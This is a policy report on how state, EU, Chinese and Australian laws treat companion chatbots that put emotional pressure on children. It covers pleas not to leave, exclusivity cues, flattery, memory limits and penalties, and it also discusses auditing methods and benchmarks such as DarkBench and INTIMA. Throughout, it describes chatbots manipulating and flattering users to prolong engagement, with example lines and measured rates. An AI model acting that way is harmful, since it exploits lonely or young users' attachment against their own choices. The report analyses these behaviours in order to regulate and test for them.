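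One of the act's eight examples fits the bedtime plea almost exactly. It covers simulated "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" in response to a user's wish to end a conversation, spend less time in the app or delete an account. Applying it requires reading both the user's goodbye and the chatbot's reply. If a chatbot says "I feel lonely tonight", the example would cover it after a goodbye but not in the middle of a story. The example is therefore narrower than New York's ban on emotional appeals and less likely to cover ordinary warmth.

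The mention of account deletion is also useful because Character.AI once used its deletion screen to put emotional pressure on departing users. Washington's act restricts "techniques", a broader term than "messages" or "outputs", so a prosecutor could at least argue that it covers such a screen.

An operator commits a breach by failing to take reasonable measures, so a single plea from its chatbot does not prove a breach. An operator that had tested its chatbot's farewells, filtered out the pleas it found and missed one in 300 would have a good defence. The operator of the app that pleads on 90 nights would have serious difficulty defending itself, because measures that fail so often are probably not reasonable. The prosecutor would still want the operator's records to establish what it had tested and whether it knew about the problem.

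Washington's act imposes what this report calls a process duty, which a prosecutor would naturally prove by showing a pattern of interactions. The act does not specify how much of a pattern is enough or set a tolerable failure rate, so reasonable people could disagree about whether an app that pleads with a user on five nights, or ten, has violated it.

The word "designed" may cause more trouble. Praise counts only if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use", and the examples about isolation and discouraging breaks have the same condition. An operator could reply that nobody designed the chatbot to behave that way, because the model learned the behavior from users' ratings. The example about goodbyes is the easiest of the group to enforce because it does not contain the word.

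It also does not cover every way of keeping a child online. The hint about one more thing does not simulate distress or loneliness, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the example about discouraging breaks, which requires showing design, or on the general definition of a manipulative technique.

### California's SB 1119

California's second companion law, approved on 10 September 2026, combines several kinds of rule. The enacted text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An operator that allows children to use a companion chatbot must take "reasonable measures to prevent" 14 kinds of behaviour towards them. These include:

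- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be sentient, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a "special or unique relationship"
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases that are supposedly needed to maintain the relationship

The third item directly bans one form of exclusivity cue, but only partially. A chatbot that says "Your sister doesn't understand you like I do" claims a special understanding without necessarily attributing it to a relationship, so the ban may not cover it.

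In California, the bedtime plea would count as a claim to have emotions and, if going to bed is a break, as discouraging a break. As in Washington, an operator could argue that its measures were reasonable if its app pleaded once, but probably not if it pleaded 90 times. But California's item on breaks doesn't require that the chatbot be designed to discourage them, and it applies whatever emotion the chatbot displays. Of the three, it best fits the hint about one more thing, which discourages the child from leaving without any show of sadness.

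The bill's restriction on flattery changed as it went through the legislature. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July restricted "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined by their likely effect on the user's autonomy. The enacted text covers praise "disproportionate to the context". Applying the July wording might have required an expert to show how constant validation affects children, whereas a judge can apply the final wording by, for example, reading a child's essay and the chatbot's comment on it. The final wording is easier to apply but is less specific about what makes flattery harmful.

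SB 1119 also requires an operator to assess and document the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take steps that reasonably reduce those risks. The operator must consider, among other harms, severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". It must also describe its methods and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify doing so.

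That last requirement makes it harder for operators to overlook emotional harm, because they have to describe how they evaluated it. It addresses part of the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which passed its tests because none of them tracked sycophancy. However, the act does not require those evaluations to cover long conversations, so an operator could test a thousand single replies without learning how its chatbot behaves after 300 nights of talking with the same user.

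The feature rules are stricter. By default, the operator must turn off push notifications for children and limit each child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The act also restricts the chatbot's memory. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum had observed that many bills required crisis resources but none set session limits. California's rule soon departed from that approach.

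A time limit would end the conversation whatever the chatbot wrote, but it would not stop the chatbot from pleading with a child to stay before the limit is reached. The act does not define when a session ends, so an operator may have to decide whether a child who returns after five minutes has started a new one. The daily limit avoids that question, but it applies only to chatbots under the same operator's control, so a child who reaches it can move to a rival's app.

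Read literally, SB 243 and SB 1119 would require no break reminders for children during the first half of 2027, though the general notice and the suicide protocol would remain in force. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy, but SB 1119 postpones its own safeguards for children until 1 July 2027.

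In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Gluck describes California's law as a governance framework and New York's as a set of categorical prohibitions. New York's approach gives a prosecutor a simpler case. California's suits the technology better, because an operator can control its testing and safeguards more reliably than it can control every sentence its chatbot produces. But enforcing California's law depends more on whether the prosecutor can obtain and understand the operator's records.

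### Foreseeable capability in Connecticut

Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The ban can therefore apply before any such interaction has occurred. The list of interactions is broader than in the other states' laws and includes offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions.

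Under this test, a prosecutor could build a case on conversations with testers. The chatbot's plea would have to fall within one of the listed interactions, but a single example would then show that the chatbot was capable of it, and published research on companion apps would help show that the operator could have foreseen it. Both hypothetical apps would be at risk before any child had used them.

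A language model is capable of writing almost anything, so if capability alone were enough to break the law, no operator could safely offer a chatbot to a minor. The limit has to come from the words "reasonably foreseeable", and a court would probably consider how easily the behaviour appears. An app that pleads on 90 nights out of 300 would clearly fail, but one that pleads only after a tester has coaxed it for an hour would be a much harder case. Frequency is not part of the test, but it would probably serve as evidence of what the operator should have expected.

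In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors' use of these products.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after other child-safety groups criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature. SB 1119 drew on the measure's framework, shifting California's focus from what a chatbot could do to the steps its operator had taken to prevent it.

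### Laws about dependence itself

The American laws mostly list behaviour that might lead to dependence. Article 14(1)(a) of the proposed EU KIDS Act instead covers design that is "likely to create emotional dependencies".

The word "likely" means that a regulator would need evidence about what the design tends to do, but would not need to find a child who had become dependent. That evidence could be the operator's own research, a controlled trial or data on how children's use changes over time. A transcript of one plea would prove very little. Transcripts of ninety pleas would be stronger evidence, but the regulator would still have to connect them to dependence.

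That connection is hard to make with the available evidence, because the month-long trials studied adults and researchers disagree about where attachment ends and dependence begins. The EU's wording comes closest to naming the harm that worries people, so violations of it may be the hardest to prove. The wording could also cover new techniques that legislators did not anticipate. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

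China's interim measures on human-like AI services instead make the provider look for dependence. Under the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, a provider would have to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence on the service, and intervene if it found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft applied to adults as well as children and called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

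Evidence of a breach of this duty is a record of warning signs that the provider missed or ignored. A single plea would not be enough, but a child trying to leave on 90 nights and staying each time might be, because the provider should have noticed that the child was struggling to stop. The duty is a pattern rule, but it requires the provider to monitor every user's emotional state. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about a divorce may not want the company to keep assessing how needy they have become.

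The Chinese draft also had a simpler rule about leaving. It would require companionship services to provide an easy way out, not obstruct users who want to go, and stop promptly when a user asks to leave with a button or a keyword. If "goodnight" counted as such a request, an app that pleaded even once with a user to stay would be in breach. Anyone could check this by saying goodbye and seeing whether the service stops, without having to decide whether its reply was manipulative. That makes the clause one of the most practical considered here.

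### Australia's content rules

Australia's online safety code deals mainly with the risks of particular kinds of content, and Fraser and colleagues found few measures in it that address the relationship between user and chatbot. A provider would typically breach the code by letting a child reach restricted material or by failing to maintain the required safeguards.

The code would not cover either invented app on the basis of its pleas alone, because "I get lonely when you leave" is not sexual, violent or about self-harm. It might cover a plea that included a threat of self-harm, but it could miss the milder pleas that most users are likely to encounter.

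### Which chatbots and which users

A prohibition is of little use if the law's definitions exclude the chatbots people use. The Future of Privacy Forum distinguishes three ways of defining a companion chatbot. California's definition is based on whether a system is capable of social interaction. New York's 2025 law uses the system's behavior, such as whether it retains information across sessions or starts emotional conversations. The GUARD Act, a federal proposal, uses whether a company designed or marketed the system for companionship.

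The differences in definition matter most for general-purpose chatbots. A definition based on how a product is marketed could leave out ChatGPT, even though many people use it for emotional support. California's definition covers systems that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, which probably describes any leading assistant. Tobey and colleagues say that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have even broader definitions, which cover software that simulates human conversation.

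S9051B has the broadest scope, covering any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service, research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite significant opposition from technology and business groups.

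It makes sense to apply a rule against pleading with children to all chatbots, because a homework assistant has no more reason to plead than a companion app has. A ban on opinions or praise is harder to justify for every chatbot, since a tutor may need to offer them. A legislature could apply a few narrow rules to all chatbots and the wider restrictions only to companions.

The laws also differ in how an operator's knowledge of a user's age affects its duties. Washington's protections for minors apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors, so an operator that never asks users their age may have fewer duties than one that does. Colorado and Georgia reduce the incentive not to ask by requiring commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach sexually explicit features.

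New York and California instead put the burden of establishing a user's age on the operator. In New York, an operator must treat a user as a child until it has used an approved method to determine otherwise, and under the act's interim rules it cannot rely on a user's claim to be an adult. California's SB 1119 lets the operator choose between determining users' ages and giving everyone the main protections for children. Both laws would therefore change the chatbot's behaviour towards adults whose age the operator has not established.

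The restrictions on emotional pressure in the New York, Washington and California laws no longer apply once an adult has passed an age check. If a chatbot pleaded on 90 nights with a 70-year-old widower not to leave, he would be entitled to little more than a notice that it is artificial and a referral if he mentioned suicide. Legislators have good reasons to give adults more freedom, but these pleas can interfere with a decision to leave at any age. Adults' main protection is still general consumer law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under such laws, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults.

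### Penalties and who may sue

The maximum penalty depends heavily on whether a law counts days, violations or affected children. New York's 2025 law allows penalties of up to $15,000 per day, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. S9051B allows up to $25,000 per violation. SB 1119 allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one.

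Suppose an app made 90 pleas to each of 1,000 children. In New York, the maximum penalty would be $2.25 billion if every plea were a separate violation, or $25 million if providing the unsafe feature to each child were one violation. It is unclear from the act which count is right. In California, if the operator's failure to take reasonable measures were one negligent violation, the maximum would be $5 million, however many pleas each child received. Counting children is a better way to penalize a pattern than counting messages, because the total does not depend on how many messages the chatbot sent.

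In addition to fines, a New York court can order an operator to give up its profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model could cost an AI company far more than a fine.

S9051B gives enforcement to the attorney general and does not create a right for families to sue. SB 243 has no civil penalties, but it lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum noted that this right to sue had drawn attention because it could lead to large claims.

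Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek penalties, and a child who has suffered actual harm can sue over most of the safeguards. For the child to sue, emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A child who only lost some sleep because of the app that pleads 90 times would probably have no claim, but a prosecutor could act before anyone became seriously ill.

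Washington makes a breach of HB 2225 an unfair or deceptive act under its consumer protection law, which both the attorney general and private citizens can enforce. But that law compensates people only for injury to their "business or property". Parents whose child bought gifts for a chatbot could cite the money spent as such an injury. They would struggle to show one if the child had only stayed up late talking to a free app.

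The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates emotional pressure from chatbots. In Australia, penalties can reach tens of millions of dollars, but the code they apply to does little about such pressure.

### Federal bills and state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a national rule. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was following three federal proposals. One was the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025 that would bar minors from using AI companions. Under that approach, the number of pleas would not matter, because the child should not have had access to the app at all. Another, the SAFE Bots Act, would set requirements for chatbots that interact with minors. House members added it to a larger package called the KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the European proposal of the same name.

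Levy's report in late October described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI", leaving the states to set the rules. A federal statute could override, or preempt, state laws, but how far would depend on its final wording. A weak national rule that replaced all state protections could leave children worse off than no federal law. A national minimum that let states go further would avoid that problem, but operators would still have to follow different rules in different states.

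President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt them, except for those protecting children. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so the chatbot laws stand unless Congress or a court removes them. Free-speech challenges are the more immediate threat. The New York, Washington and California acts all state that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survive, so New York could lose its ban on flattery and keep its ban on encouraging secrecy.

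### The wording compared

The table applies each law to the two invented apps. For the European and Chinese measures, it uses the proposed and draft wording.

| Law | Whom the rule protects | What proves a breach | One plea in 300 nights | 90 pleas in 300 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2025 and California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for minors in California | A missing notice or crisis protocol | No breach | No breach |
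| New York S9051B | Minors, and users whose age is unchecked | One listed output | Probably a breach | Breach |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Lack of reasonable measures | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
| California SB 1119 | Children, and all users if the operator does not determine ages | Lack of reasonable measures, or a missing assessment or default setting | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
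| Connecticut | Minors | Foreseeable capability of a listed interaction | Possible breach, if the list covers pleas | Breach, if the list covers pleas |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14(1)(a) | Children | Design likely to create emotional dependencies | Very weak evidence | Some evidence, but not enough alone |
| China's draft measures | All users | Failure to respond to dependence, or obstruction of a user who wants to leave | Possible breach of the exit rule | Probable breach of the exit rule, and possibly of the duty to intervene |
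| Australia's code | Mainly children | Access to restricted content, or missing safeguards | No breach | No breach |

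## Rules on what a chatbot may remember

New York and California have restricted what a chatbot may remember about a child, and the European Commission has proposed to do the same. Though the three rules look similar, they differ on what the chatbot may remember when a child returns the day after confiding something important.

### How an old confidence reaches a new reply

Whatever a chatbot seems to remember is text that the operator's software has added to the model's input. Suppose Leila, aged 14, told a chatbot on Monday that nerves had made her sick before her French oral, and that her mother didn't know. On Thursday she opens a new conversation and writes, "I've got a presentation tomorrow." The software may draw on four kinds of memory:

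| Kind of memory | What the software adds to the model's input on Thursday |
|---|---|
| Current conversation | Everything Leila and the chatbot have written since she opened it |
| Saved facts | Short notes, such as "Leila, 14, has a dog" |
| Summary of past chats | "Leila gets anxious about speaking in class" |
| Retrieved passages | Monday's message about the French oral, word for word |

To find relevant passages, the software compares meanings. A separate model turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software does the same with the new message and calculates how close two lists, *a* and *b*, are:

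similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers, where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two. Suppose Thursday's message is (0.9, 0.3), the remark about the French oral is (0.8, 0.5) and a chat about the dog is (0.1, 0.9). The remark about the oral then scores 0.97 and the chat about the dog scores 0.42, so the software gives the model the remark about the oral, even though "oral" and "presentation" are different words.

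The model might then write, "Shall we practise the opening, since you felt so sick before your French oral?", which would probably help. It could also use the same passage to write, "You can always tell me what you can't tell your mum", which is an exclusivity cue. A limit on memory would prevent both replies, while an output rule could prevent the harmful one and still allow the helpful one.

Old information can also shape a reply without appearing in it. If the summary describes Leila as anxious, the model may answer more gently. Her mother could not tell from the reply that it drew on Monday's conversation, but the operator could, because its software assembled the model's input. Operators therefore need to examine what information goes into each response, as Brinsa advises.

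### Does memory make people more attached?

Shi and colleagues argue that memory across sessions "builds relational familiarity and accelerates attachment". They rely on other people's research for this claim. The 28-day ChatGPT trial behind their main argument varied the topic and the voice but did not vary memory.

The month-long British trial of warmer and colder chatbots is a more direct test because it also compared models with and without memory. Memory made little difference, and warm versions seemed more personalised even without it. These results give little support for treating memory as a major cause of attachment, and they suggest that a companion chatbot without memory could still make users feel known.

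The trial is less informative about the people these laws protect. Its participants were adults who talked to the model for 100 to 200 minutes over the month, and a teenager can spend that long with a companion chatbot in a weekend. The trial also did not single out the replies that worry legislators most, such as a companion bringing up a user's loneliness just as the user tries to leave.

Memory could also increase sycophancy, because a chatbot that has stored a user's opinions can agree with them before the user repeats them. This effect is hard to establish from ordinary conversations. For example, the GPT-4.1 chatbot that gradually asked distressed users fewer questions had persistent memory, but memory may not have caused the change. A better test would be to ask the same model the same question with and without a user's stored history, and compare how often it agreed with the user.

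Some reasons for limiting memory do not depend on attachment. Storing children's confidences creates a privacy risk, since thieves can steal them and companies can find new uses for them. American legislators also worry that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, a concern stated in the findings of Senate bill S. 4199 (published on govinfo). The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) gives a similar reason for the time and memory limits in another federal proposal. This is a good reason to limit how much old text the software feeds to the model, but it hardly applies to a one-line note about an allergy.

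### Storing a confidence and using it

An operator can stop a chatbot from using a past conversation by deleting it, which also means nobody else can use it, steal it or demand it in court. The operator can also keep the conversation but never give it to the model. The chatbot then appears to have forgotten it, although the operator still has the record.

The memory clauses in New York, California and the EU proposal all restrict the use of stored information, but none sets a deadline for deleting ordinary conversations. This leaves much of the privacy risk in place, though it can also leave evidence for later investigations.

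California came close to adopting a deletion rule. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the June 2026 draft of SB 1119 would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" unless a parent agreed to memory. The operator would have had to delete each conversation permanently within 48 hours.

The legislature dropped that requirement, and the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) instead requires operators to preserve some conversations. If an operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep any record that indicates self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time. The law also limits the use of personal information from children's chats, broadly to providing the service, protecting safety and security,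 or meeting legal obligations.

### New York's twelve-hour limit

S9051B bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user", if the user provided it "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session". Whichever limit comes first applies. If Leila confides something at 9 p.m., the chatbot may use it until 9 a.m. as long as she stays in the same session. Once she starts a new session, even at 9:35 p.m., the chatbot may no longer use it.

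The twelve-hour limit stops operators from getting round the rule by treating months of conversation as one session. But the New York State Senate's text of the act does not define a session, so within those twelve hours an operator could decide that one ends when the child closes the app, or after an hour without messages. The attorney general could settle this by regulation.

The limit is also awkward to apply within a single long conversation. Read literally, it would require the software to stop sending Leila's remark to the model after twelve hours, while still sending her questions about French grammar. Sorting personal remarks from the rest requires a classifier, which will make mistakes. The easiest way to comply would be to clear everything, including the grammar questions.

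The clause has no exception for safety, and neither a child nor a parent can waive it. As Brinsa points out, an operator's benign reason for remembering something does not make the use lawful. Adults who have not passed an age check also lose this kind of memory, so a 45-year-old who mentioned having diabetes last week would have to mention it again before asking for a recipe.

One remembered remark is enough for a breach, but to prove it an enforcer must compare the chatbot's reply with what the user disclosed earlier and know when the sessions began and ended. The clause therefore works as a pattern rule, even though the act presents it as a ban on a feature.

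### California's default

SB 1119 restricts "persistent conversational memory", which it defines as the "incorporation of prior conversations for use in future conversations". For children, memory must be off by default, and only a parent who has linked an account can turn it on. An inspector could check most of this by creating a child's account and looking at the settings.

The definition of memory excludes several uses of old information, so an operator doesn't need a parent's permission for them. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, these are uses necessary to keep the child safe, identify the user, maintain the device's configuration or "enable user preferences", including educational settings.

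The law is more lenient towards 16- and 17-year-olds. They may reopen and continue a stored conversation if the operator does not use such conversations to build a lasting profile of them. This implies that for younger children, reopening a stored conversation may count as a form of memory that requires a parent's approval.

The rules for older teenagers are clumsily drafted. One line requires operators to disable memory for children by default, while another lets them provide it by default to older teenagers if they have effective controls. The sensible reading is that older teenagers are an exception. The controls must stop memory from weakening the operator's safety measures, for instance by preventing the chatbot from returning to subjects the operator has identified as risky. The operator chooses those subjects, so if it leaves out loneliness, the chatbot may keep raising the topic with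 a lonely 16-year-old.

An operator that applies these defaults to everyone instead of determining users' ages may change them only for people it actually knows are not children.

### The European proposal

Article 14(1)(b) of Europe's proposed KIDS Act would stop companions and general-purpose chatbots from using, by default, information or analysis derived from a minor's previous interactions, except where necessary for safety (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

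The proposal covers every subject, whereas New York's clause covers only health, well-being and personal matters. The word "analysis" also helps the proposal cover inferences. If Leila writes mostly after midnight and the software infers that she sleeps badly, that inference is clearly analysis derived from her interactions. In New York, an operator could argue that Leila never provided it. California's enacted definition is also less explicit than its June draft, which mentioned "information or analysis".

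Recital 32, part of the proposal's explanatory introduction, gives two reasons for the rule: persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information, and it can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time. Restricting how a system uses its memory may help with the harmful patterns, but it doesn't stop sensitive information from accumulating, so EU data-protection law would have to limit what operators keep.

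Galissaire also describes the restriction as a default, which implies that someone can change it. If the child can switch memory on, a companion chatbot could ask the child to do so. California's law avoids this by leaving the decision to a parent, although a parent may agree without realising how the child uses the app.

### Three hard cases

The table assumes a 13-year-old whose default settings nobody has changed. In each case, the child returns the next day.

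| What the child told the chatbot yesterday | New York | California | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about suicide" | May not use it | May use it for safety | May use it if necessary for safety |
| "I'm allergic to peanuts" | May not use it | May use it for safety | Probably may use it for safety |
| Answers to a fractions exercise | Probably may use them, but not personal remarks made alongside | May use educational settings, but the answers themselves probably need a parent's permission | May not use them |

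**Suicidal thoughts.** If the child now asks for help finding a new home for her dog, the request is ordinary on its own but could be a warning sign after yesterday's message. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant for this situation and carry such warning signs into later conversations. Read literally, New York's clause forbids a chatbot from using such a summary with a minor. The act also restricts unprompted questions about a user's emotions, so the chatbot might violate it by asking how she was feeling today.

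An operator in New York would have some options left. It could respond fully and refer her to a crisis line on the first evening, while it may still use the information. Its staff could also follow up, because the act restricts the chatbot's features rather than what people do.

S9051B leaves the state's 2025 companion law in force, including its requirement for a crisis protocol. But an operator can satisfy that requirement on the evening of the disclosure, so it does not clearly authorise the chatbot to remember the disclosure the next day. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue a company for protecting a suicidal child, but a cautious company lawyer might still advise letting the chatbot forget what the child said.

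California and the EU proposal allow the chatbot to take yesterday's message into account, but neither requires it to. An operator that switched off all memory would comply with either memory clause. A legislature that wants continuity in a crisis has to require it separately.

A child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Under New York's law, the chatbot may be unable to use the earlier information. Brinsa thinks this example, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, should trouble even the law's supporters.

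The chatbot could still tell every child that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous for anyone with an allergy, because that requires no memory. The problem is greater when the child asks for snack ideas and the chatbot, which doesn't remember the allergy, suggests peanut butter on toast. New York's clause covers information obtained from the user, so a parent might be able to enter the allergy when setting up the account. That would be sensible, but it depends on the parent thinking of it.

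California's safety exclusion fits this case well. The European exception probably does too, although the final text should specify that "safety" includes physical safety as well as mental health.

New York may be the most permissive for the tutoring task. A pupil's mistakes with fractions are arguably not "matters personal to the user", so a chatbot tutor could remember them and continue where the lesson stopped. If the pupil had explained that dyslexia made the questions hard to read, the tutor could not remember that, though it may be the most useful fact for teaching that pupil. The exemption for research and technical assistance might cover a tutoring tool, but only if the tool cannot respond on other subjects.

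In California, the tutor may keep a student's preferred reading level because it is an educational setting. A record of every wrong answer goes beyond a setting, so a 13-year-old would probably need a parent's permission for the tutor to keep one. A 16-year-old could reopen the old conversation. Under the European proposal, the tutor would start again, because the safety exception does not cover help with fractions.

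In all three places, the pupil could paste yesterday's work into the new conversation, which is a tolerable inconvenience for homework. A determined user could restore a companion's memory the same way, as some people in delusional spirals did.

New York's rule therefore most restricts the memories that may protect a child, while the European proposal most restricts memories of harmless schoolwork. California's comes closest to separating the two, but under its exclusion for safety, an operator might keep nearly everything a lonely child confides because it could be relevant to safety.

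A narrower exception would also control how the chatbot uses what it keeps. The chatbot could use yesterday's message to respond more carefully or offer a crisis line, but it should not use it to say something like "I've been thinking about you all night."

### Other ways to limit memory

A page where users can see and edit what the chatbot has stored lets them correct mistakes and delete confidences they regret. It suits adults, who can decide how much continuity they want. The page has to include summaries and retrievable conversations, because deleting the note "anxious about speaking in class" achieves little if the chatbot can still retrieve the message it came from. Many users would never open the page, and a child may be proud of how much a companion remembers, so the page is a weak substitute for a protective default.

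A rule could let chatbots remember only what they need for tasks or safety. An operator could keep separate stores, so that a tutoring chatbot finds yesterday's exercise but not a remark about the pupil's parents. But people confide while doing something else. Shi and colleagues describe a worker who vents about a colleague while drafting an email, and a patient who reveals anxiety while preparing questions for a doctor. Software would have to separate the task from the feelings around it, and sometimes it would fail. Still, this rule handles all three hard cases better than a general ban, because some sorting errors would do less harm than forgetting everything.

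**Expiry dates.** The *Youth AI Privacy Act One Pager* from Senator Markey's office describes a federal bill that would let chatbots personalise replies to minors using only "recently collected data". No single cutoff for "recent" suits every kind of information. Homework may matter for a week, a suicidal crisis for months, and a peanut allergy for life.

An expiry date also restricts memory least for the heaviest users. With a 30-day limit, a chatbot could always draw on 1,200 recent messages from a child who sends 40 every night, but only about 80 to 120 from a child who sends 40 once a fortnight. The limit also has to run from the original disclosure. If the software rewrites its summary every week and each version starts a new 30-day period, it could keep what a child confided indefinitely.

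**Caps on emotional memory.** Shi and colleagues would cap memory across sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, for adults as well as children. This would limit the kind of memory they suspect speeds up attachment, while leaving most practical uses alone. They do not suggest how large the cap should be, and the operator would have to detect when a conversation had become emotional.

The cap would also affect people with good reasons to want continuity. A widow might have to tell the chatbot every evening that her husband had died. Because the British trial found that memory had so little effect on attachment, the case for imposing the cap on adults is weak. Operators could instead offer a setting that keeps emotional conversations out of memory, with an exception for signs of suicide or self-harm.

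## Testing chatbots with simulated users over many sessions

An inspector can check an app's settings to see whether its memory is on. Learning how the chatbot uses those memories takes longer, because someone has to confide in it, come back on other days and record its replies. A simulated user, a model or script that plays a user, can do this hundreds of times without exposing a vulnerable person to harm.

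### Building the test

Suppose an inspector suspects that a companion app gives lonely users more exclusivity cues than other users. The inspector first invents Ines, who is 42, works in a library, has a sister nearby and has been lonely since her divorce. A control profile describes the same woman, except that she has plenty of company. The two simulated users mention their sister equally often, so the chatbot has equal opportunity to criticise the sister in both cases.

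Two profiles cannot represent all users, so researchers generate many. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined attributes such as age, mood and finances into 39,000 candidate profiles. It used a model to remove contradictory ones, such as a married schoolchild, and then sampled 100 profiles for each of 13 kinds of harm. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to condense real chatbot histories into profiles, one for each of the 22 adults who had donated them. The median history had 364 sessions.

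The next step is to write the user's messages. A fixed script gives every chatbot the same input, but the script stops making sense if the chatbot asks something unexpected. A language model can respond to what the chatbot writes, but it tends to sound like a polite assistant. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, therefore instructs its simulated users not to thank the chatbot at every turn and allows them to write fragments and rambling sentences. Min and colleagues combined both methods, using a model to generate the everyday conversation and scripts for a mental health crisis and the user's later returns to the subject.

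The chatbot's memory has to stay on throughout the test, and time has to pass between sessions. Researchers with direct access to a model can build a memory for it and supply invented dates instead of waiting months. In Min and colleagues' test, the assistant could save or delete facts after each session, and each saved fact carried a simulated date. This method is fast, but it tests the researchers' imitation of a product. A 30-day test on a live app takes 30 days, but it includes the operator's own memory system, hidden instructions and notifications.

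Testing needs a phone to record notifications, because a test that records only the chat would miss a re-engagement prompt on the lock screen. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, on factory-reset phones. They recorded any notifications that arrived after 4 and 25 hours away from each app, then reopened the app and sent a message. Ines should likewise say goodbye each evening and sometimes stay away for a day or two.

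Researchers followed each script by hand in that study, but software can also operate accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes how language models ran accounts on a social network. The models liked, followed or ignored posts as each account's invented owner might have.

People or judge models then label the behaviours. A judge model is a language model used to classify replies, for example by whether they contain an exclusivity cue. Its input should not reveal which profile a conversation came from. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a simulation of students who consult AI, a label naming the type of chatbot influenced the model that assessed the effects.

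Finally, the inspector compares Ines with her control. The choice of control depends on the question being tested. For example, the inspector could run Ines again with memory off to test whether memory changes how the app treats her.

### Tests of a single reply

DarkBench, INTIMA and SHIELD cover one turn only. The tester sends one message, and the chatbot replies once.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sent 660 prompts to 14 models to measure how often they produced six dark patterns. On average, 48% of replies showed the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 77% for "user retention", which means trying to build a sense of friendship with the user. In the retention prompts, users ask for friendship and emotional support, so the 77% doesn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. All 14 models date from before 2025,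 so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 with 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about emotional relationships with AI. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. The gap was widest in Gemma-3 and narrowest in Phi-4. The rarest of the encouraging behaviours was suggesting that the AI was better than human company.

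Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when a prompt concerned love or friendship. But when users revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness, Claude and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries. A single overall score would not show this difference.

Some of INTIMA's prompts mention a long relationship with the model, although the model has no record of one. These prompts test how a model responds when a user claims a shared past, but not how it behaves after months of real conversation.

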